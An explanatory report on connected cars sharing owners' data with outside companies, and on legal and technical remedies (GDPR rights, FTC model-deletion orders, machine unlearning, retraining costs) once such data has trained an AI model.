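Outsiders can record what a car transmits, so they don't have to rely entirely on companies' statements. In September 2026, researchers at Northeastern University, working with the consumer group Consumer Reports, published a study of 21 recent vehicles sold in the United States and 30 of the makers' phone apps. TechRadar's *Nearly every automaker sent data to outside companies* reports that the researchers used Consumer Reports' own vehicles and test centre. They captured Wi-Fi and mobile-network traffic to map where each car sent data and, where possible, what the data contained. Most of the traffic was encrypted (Laskov, 2026, *A car hacker’s gold mine for connected cars*), so they could often see the destination but not the contents.

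Nineteen of the 21 vehicles contacted at least one outside company over Wi-Fi. These contacts included advertising and tracking domains (James, 2026, *Study finds many new cars share your data with third-party companies*). Of the 30 apps, 28 sent data to at least one outside advertising or analytics company (Broderick, 2026, *Your car may be sharing data with Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft*). Using an app alongside the car roughly doubled the car's exposure to such companies on average (Clark, 2026, *New Cars Are Spying On You*).

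Clark reports that seven apps sent sensitive details, such as a VIN, email address, phone number or precise location, to companies associated with advertising and tracking. Some sent a VIN together with an email address or location, which makes it easy to connect a car with a person. TechRadar overstated the result in its headline, which put the number of apps sending personal information to data brokers at 28.

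The biggest recipients included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all of which develop general AI models. This doesn't show that any of them trained a model on the data, because a car may contact Google for a map, or Amazon because the carmaker rents its servers.

The study also can't show whether a carmaker passes data to an affiliated lab. Recording a car's traffic captures data only on its way from the car or phone to a server. If the carmaker later copies a clip from its server to the lab's, that copy never passes through the car's connection. A clip on its way to Tesla would look the same to the researchers whether Tesla kept it for driving software or gave it to SpacexAI. Similarly, when GM was selling data to LexisNexis, a recording of a GM car's traffic would probably have shown data going to OnStar and nothing about insurers.

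Traffic tests work better for checking promises about what data leaves the car. Encryption hides the contents of an upload but not its approximate size, and a video clip is much larger than a status report. A researcher could switch off Data Sharing in a Tesla, drive it for a month and see whether uploads of several megabytes continued. Crash clips would complicate the test, because Tesla collects those even when Data Sharing is off.

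### Asking the company

A customer in the EU can ask the carmaker, because Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to know why a company processes their data and who has received it. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that the company must name the actual recipients if the person asks, unless it cannot identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. An owner could therefore ask Tesla whether it has sent her data to SpacexAI, and "our partners" would not be a sufficient answer.

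This works best for data that the maker still links to her, such as service records or a crash clip. For fleet-learning clips, Tesla would say that it can't tell which ones came from her car. Privacy4Cars has compared how 49 car brands respond to owners who want their data, according to Automotive Fleet's *Privacy4Cars Study Reveals How 49 Auto Brands Handle Consumer Data Rights*. Such comparisons can show whether a brand replies, but not whether its reply about a transfer is true. The FTC alleged that OkCupid falsely told its users that no transfer had happened. Even a false written reply is useful evidence if a regulator later investigates.

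### Securities filings

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose certain dealings with insiders and related companies, and they can face lawsuits if they mislead investors. SpaceX's May filing, for example, revealed the Macrohard project and xAI's purchases from Tesla. A large paid licence for car footage might well appear in such a filing.

A free transfer of data is much less likely to appear in these filings. Clarifai paid nothing for OkCupid's photos, so there was no sum to report. Companies also write the filings for investors, who may not care about a transfer that matters a lot to the people in the clips.

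### Keeping the old versions

Companies can overwrite a policy or summary at any time, so someone has to save the earlier text. Reuters needed an archived copy of Starlink's old policy to show what had changed. Blankvoort and colleagues saved a copy of every summary they graded, and their laboratory's website hosts one of Meta's.

An archive can show how a company's training summary changed between versions. The July version of xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) listed "social media posts", which became "X social media posts" in the August version. The July version also gave "certain photographs" as an example of the images that trained Grok 4.5. The August version leaves photographs out, although that part of the training was already complete. The deletion may mean nothing, since both lists give only examples, but a journalist or regulator could ask SpacexAI why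 it made the change.

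## What can be done once the model has been trained?

Suppose the car's owner learns that the carmaker's sister company trained its general model on her clip of the clinic street. The carmaker can quickly delete the file, but nobody can remove the clip's effect on the model as easily, because every later batch of training data adjusted weights that the clip had already helped to change. Even if the sister company had logged the clip's own adjustment, subtracting it would not produce the model that training without the clip would have produced.

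### The remedies, from mildest to most severe

The mildest remedy is to stop using new data for training, as X committed to doing with some Europeans' posts in 2024, but this protects only future recordings.

Deleting the stored data goes further, because no later model can train on the clip and no labeller or hacker can watch it. This may help the woman filmed outside the clinic more than any change to the model would, because the archive holds a recognisable picture of her and the model probably doesn't.

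A lab can also filter the model's outputs, for example by blocking answers that contain personal details. The model still contains what it learned, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without the filter. Filtering therefore gives little protection when developers release a model for download.

Only deleting the model, or retraining it from scratch without the disputed data, reliably removes the data's influence.

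Damages compensate people but don't change the model. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The CJEU held in 2023 that a breach alone is not enough, but that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for a Facebook user who had lost control of their data through scraping. At that rate, 100,000 successful claimants would cost a lab €10 million. Bystanders would rarely be among them, since they seldom know that a clip of them exists.

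### Everalbum, Alexa and Ring

American regulators have imposed remedies at the severe end of this range since 2021. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and used its customers' pictures to develop face-recognition software. The FTC alleged that the company had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they switched it on, but had activated it automatically for most of them. The FTC also alleged that the company had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

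The FTC's settlement with Everalbum appears to be the first to make a company delete both improperly obtained data and the technology built from it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021). The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with Ever users' biometric information and to confirm under penalty of perjury that it had done so.

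In 2023 the FTC brought two cases against Amazon businesses whose products record people at home. It alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant indefinitely and had ignored parents' requests to delete them. It also alleged that Ring, which makes home security cameras, had let employees and contractors watch customers' videos. Amazon paid a $25 million penalty over Alexa, and the FTC has sent Ring customers more than $5.6 million in refunds.

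| Company | What it had to delete | What it could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos from closed accounts, face data created without consent, and all models built with Ever users' biometric information | Photos from open accounts, and models built without Ever data |
| Amazon, for Alexa (2023) | Recordings and location data that customers had asked it to delete, and children's data from profiles unused for 18 months | Models it had already built with that data |
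| Ring (2023) | Videos from before March 2018 that staff had reviewed and annotated for research, older face data, and models developed from that review | Later videos, and any model that was "technically infeasible" to delete |

The Alexa order places the weakest limits on models. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) prohibits Amazon from using deleted recordings to create or improve a model, but expressly allows it to use models created before the deletion. Amazon could therefore keep using a speech model that had already been trained on children's voices.

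The exceptions in Ring's deletion order would matter more for a general-purpose model. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required Ring to delete only models that it could reasonably identify as products of the annotated videos, so a company with poor records might have less to delete. If Ring considered deletion infeasible, its chief executive had to swear to that and explain why. Any company can delete a file, so this second exception would be most useful to one that had merged the affected model into a larger one. A lab does this by design when it trains one general model on thousands of sources.

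The order against Everalbum had less effect than its terms suggest. The company, by then called Paravision, told Biometric Update that it had closed the Ever app in August 2020 and released a new model the next month, trained without Ever users' data. The model it lost was therefore already outdated, and it paid no fine.

### Has any order reached a large general model?

No regulator appears to have ordered a company to delete a large general-purpose model. The models in these cases were built for narrow tasks, such as recognising faces.

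The closest parallel to a carmaker passing customer data to its affiliated lab comes from South Korea. Kakao Pay, a payment service, sent its users' data to Alipay without their consent. Alipay used the data to build a model that scored how likely Apple App Store customers were to have enough money to pay. In January 2025 the country's privacy regulator, PIPC (2025), fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and ordered Alipay to destroy the model, even though Kakao Pay had supplied the data. In June 2026 a Seoul court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to its own penalties, Edaily reported.

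The Cross-Border Data Forum counts only one decision on generative AI by a European data protection authority, and that decision no longer stands. Regulators have more often negotiated. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that ten developers changed their data protection practices, or promised to, after the UK regulator intervened.

The FTC has become less willing to order deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador called the deletion of data and algorithms "the more extreme measures", though he kept all options open (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The OkCupid settlement, which the FTC announced the same day, required no deletion. Clarifai deleted the photos and its models anyway, but that was more than 11 years after the transfer, and the models had probably lost most of their commercial value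 by then.

### Models trained unlawfully in the EU

EU regulators can order a company to erase a model, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats this as a last resort. Its Opinion 28/2024 first lists milder measures, such as a fine, a temporary restriction on processing, or erasure of the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, a regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The measure must be proportionate, and regulators may consider the risk to people, how serious the breach was, how much data it involved, whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether the company could retrain the model instead.

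What happens to the model afterwards depends on whether it still contains personal data and who runs it.

If a lab trains a model unlawfully and then runs it while it still contains personal data, running the model can also be unlawful. A lab that relies on legitimate interests to run the model must count the unlawful training against itself when it weighs those interests.

A second company that deploys such a model has its own duty to check whether it was trained lawfully. If a navigation company licenses the sister company's model, for example, it should ask where the training video came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. The check should be more thorough when the deployment is riskier for people in the training data. Once a regulator has ruled against the lab, the navigation company can't claim it didn't know. Businesses that build on Grok are not yet in that position,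 because the Irish inquiry into its training on X posts is still open.

The third case helps developers most. If a lab trained a model unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it and that the earlier breach should not affect its use. Regulators could still act against the training itself, but they would find it hard to justify erasing a model that no longer holds anyone's data. Labs therefore have a strong incentive to prove anonymity after training.

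### Opting out too late

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. If the owner had validly agreed to general AI training and changed her mind a year later, the lab would not have broken the law by training on her clips. It would have to stop using them and, unless it had another legal basis, delete its copies. The carmaker would have to tell the lab about the withdrawal, if feasible.

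Whether her withdrawal also affects the model depends again on whether the model contains her personal data. If it does, storing and running the model continues to process that data, which needs a legal basis. If it doesn't, her right covers only the archived data. Copyright law has a similar dispute over whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. Hacker (2026) notes that the courts in *Getty Images v Stability AI* in Britain and *GEMA v OpenAI* in Germany reached different answers.

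A Starlink customer who opts out today may keep her data out of the next training run, but the setting can't remove it from a model that has already trained on it. The data may also affect the next version, because developers often build a new version by training an old one further, as SpacexAI did when it turned Grok 4.5 into Grok 4.6. An opt-out takes full effect only when the developer next trains a model from scratch.

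An opt-out is easy to honour before training begins. For trained models, the EDPB suggests letting people report cases where a model repeats their data, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and test ways to remove it. This could help a customer whose address turns up in a chatbot's answer, but a bystander would first have to find out that the model could describe her.

### Machine unlearning

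Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The exact method is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, which leaves no trace of it, provided the developer found every copy.

Developers can reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning by planning for it. In a design published in 2021, they divide the training data into shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. Removing a clip then requires retraining only one model, which with 20 shards takes about a twentieth of the computation. But each model learns from less data, which usually makes it worse, and requests soon spread across the shards. After 100 requests for clips in random shards, there is only a 0.6% chance that a given model has not needed retraining.

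Approximate methods leave most of the model alone and are far cheaper. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, sort them into three groups. Some rewrite the user's question, and others change how the system chooses its words. Both leave the weights untouched, so the information is still there, as it is with an output filter. The third group continues training in order to maximise

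average of l(z) over the data to forget + λ × average of R(z) over a sample of data to keep

Here l(z) is the model's error on an item, so the first part trains the model to get the unwanted items wrong. R(z) rewards the model for preserving its performance on everything else, and λ sets the weight of that reward.

Hu and colleagues tested five methods of this kind. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, trained a model to memorise the details, and then made it unlearn some of them. After one method, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But the method had pushed the right answers to the bottom of the model's ranking, so the researchers recovered up to 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes by picking, for each character, the letter or digit the model rated least likely.

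Other tests have also found that information can remain in a model after unlearning. *DurableUn*, by Khan and Sohel (2026), tested models that had been compressed, as developers often do to make them cheaper to run. Storing each weight in four bits restored content that seven unlearning methods had apparently removed, while milder eight-bit compression did not. Hu and colleagues found that compression recovered little of the private information in their tests, so the weakness seems to depend on the kind of data. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) presents a method that reads a model's internal states and can reveal information even when the model fails every multiple-choice question about it. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that high scores on ordinary forgetting tests give a false sense of security, because those tests don't include questions designed to coax the information out.

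These experiments mostly concern text that a model had learned thoroughly. Several, including Hu and colleagues' test, need access to the weights, so someone typing questions into a closed chatbot couldn't run them. A single street clip among millions has probably left much less in the model to recover.

For the same reason, a lab would struggle to prove that its model had unlearned the clip. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which sets out tests for models that handle both images and text, checks whether an unlearned model relearns the topic faster than a reference model trained without the disputed data. A lab with a leading general model has no such reference unless it pays to retrain its model without that data, which unlearning was supposed to avoid.

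Unlearning methods that raise the model's error on the unwanted data need that data as input, so a lab can't use them after deleting it. If a carmaker has removed the link between clips and owners, it can't find an owner's clips to give to the lab.

### What would retraining cost?

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and took 246 million hours of H100 chip time. The estimate is rough because it relies on vague public statements by Grok's developer. Repeating the run on 200,000 such chips would take about seven weeks.

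Suppose a model that cost the same to train used 30 trillion tokens, including the carmaker's 120 million clips at 9,000 tokens each. The 30 trillion and 9,000 figures are assumptions, and there is no evidence that Grok 4 was trained on customers' clips. The table assumes that every token costs the same to train on.

| Data in dispute | Share of the training tokens | Share of the original cost |
|---|---|---|
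| One clip | 1 in 3.3 billion | 15 cents |
| The clips of 1% of owners | 0.036% | about $180,000 |
| The whole archive | 3.6% | about $18 million |

Retraining without the data would cost at least $470 million in every row. Removing the whole archive would cost about 27 times as much as the lab spent on training on it. The cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, according to Epoch AI, although better chips make it cheaper to repeat an old run.

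A lab can reduce the cost of retraining by planning ahead. If it trains on everything else first, saves a copy of the model, and adds the customers' clips only in the last tenth of the run, it can return to the saved copy and repeat that tenth for about $49 million. It can also leave the clips out of the next model it trains from scratch, which costs almost nothing, but the old model stays in use until then.

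### Is deleting the model out of proportion?

Supporters of model deletion argue that a company that keeps the model keeps what it gained by breaking the law. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum settlement "an important course correction" because earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep technology improved with illegally obtained data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model is a product of its data, so deleting only the data leaves the benefit in place. Financial penalties may do little to deter large companies. Amazon's $25 million penalty, for example, was less than half an hour of its 2023 sales.

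The objection to deletion is that it punishes a company for the whole model when only a small part of the data is in dispute. Destroying a $490 million model over $18 million worth of training would also hurt everyone who relies on it for work unrelated to cars. The FTC's leadership has become receptive to such arguments. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the agency withdrew a 2024 order against a maker of AI writing software, partly because the order held back innovation.

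The claim that only deleting the model deters companies is stronger in the United States than in the EU. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so without deletion the company may lose nothing. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a group's worldwide annual turnover, which would exceed the cost of retraining a model like Grok 4 for any group with a turnover above about $12 billion. A large fine would remove the company's gain while letting users keep the model.

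A threat also has to be believable. Labs know that a regulator that hesitates to destroy a model with millions of users will probably never do it. The regulator could more credibly order a lab to leave the clips out of its next model and withdraw the old one by a fixed date. That would cost much less than immediate retraining, but the order would have to come quickly. Everalbum had already replaced its model when its order arrived, so the order cost it little, and one that takes years would cost a lab just as little.
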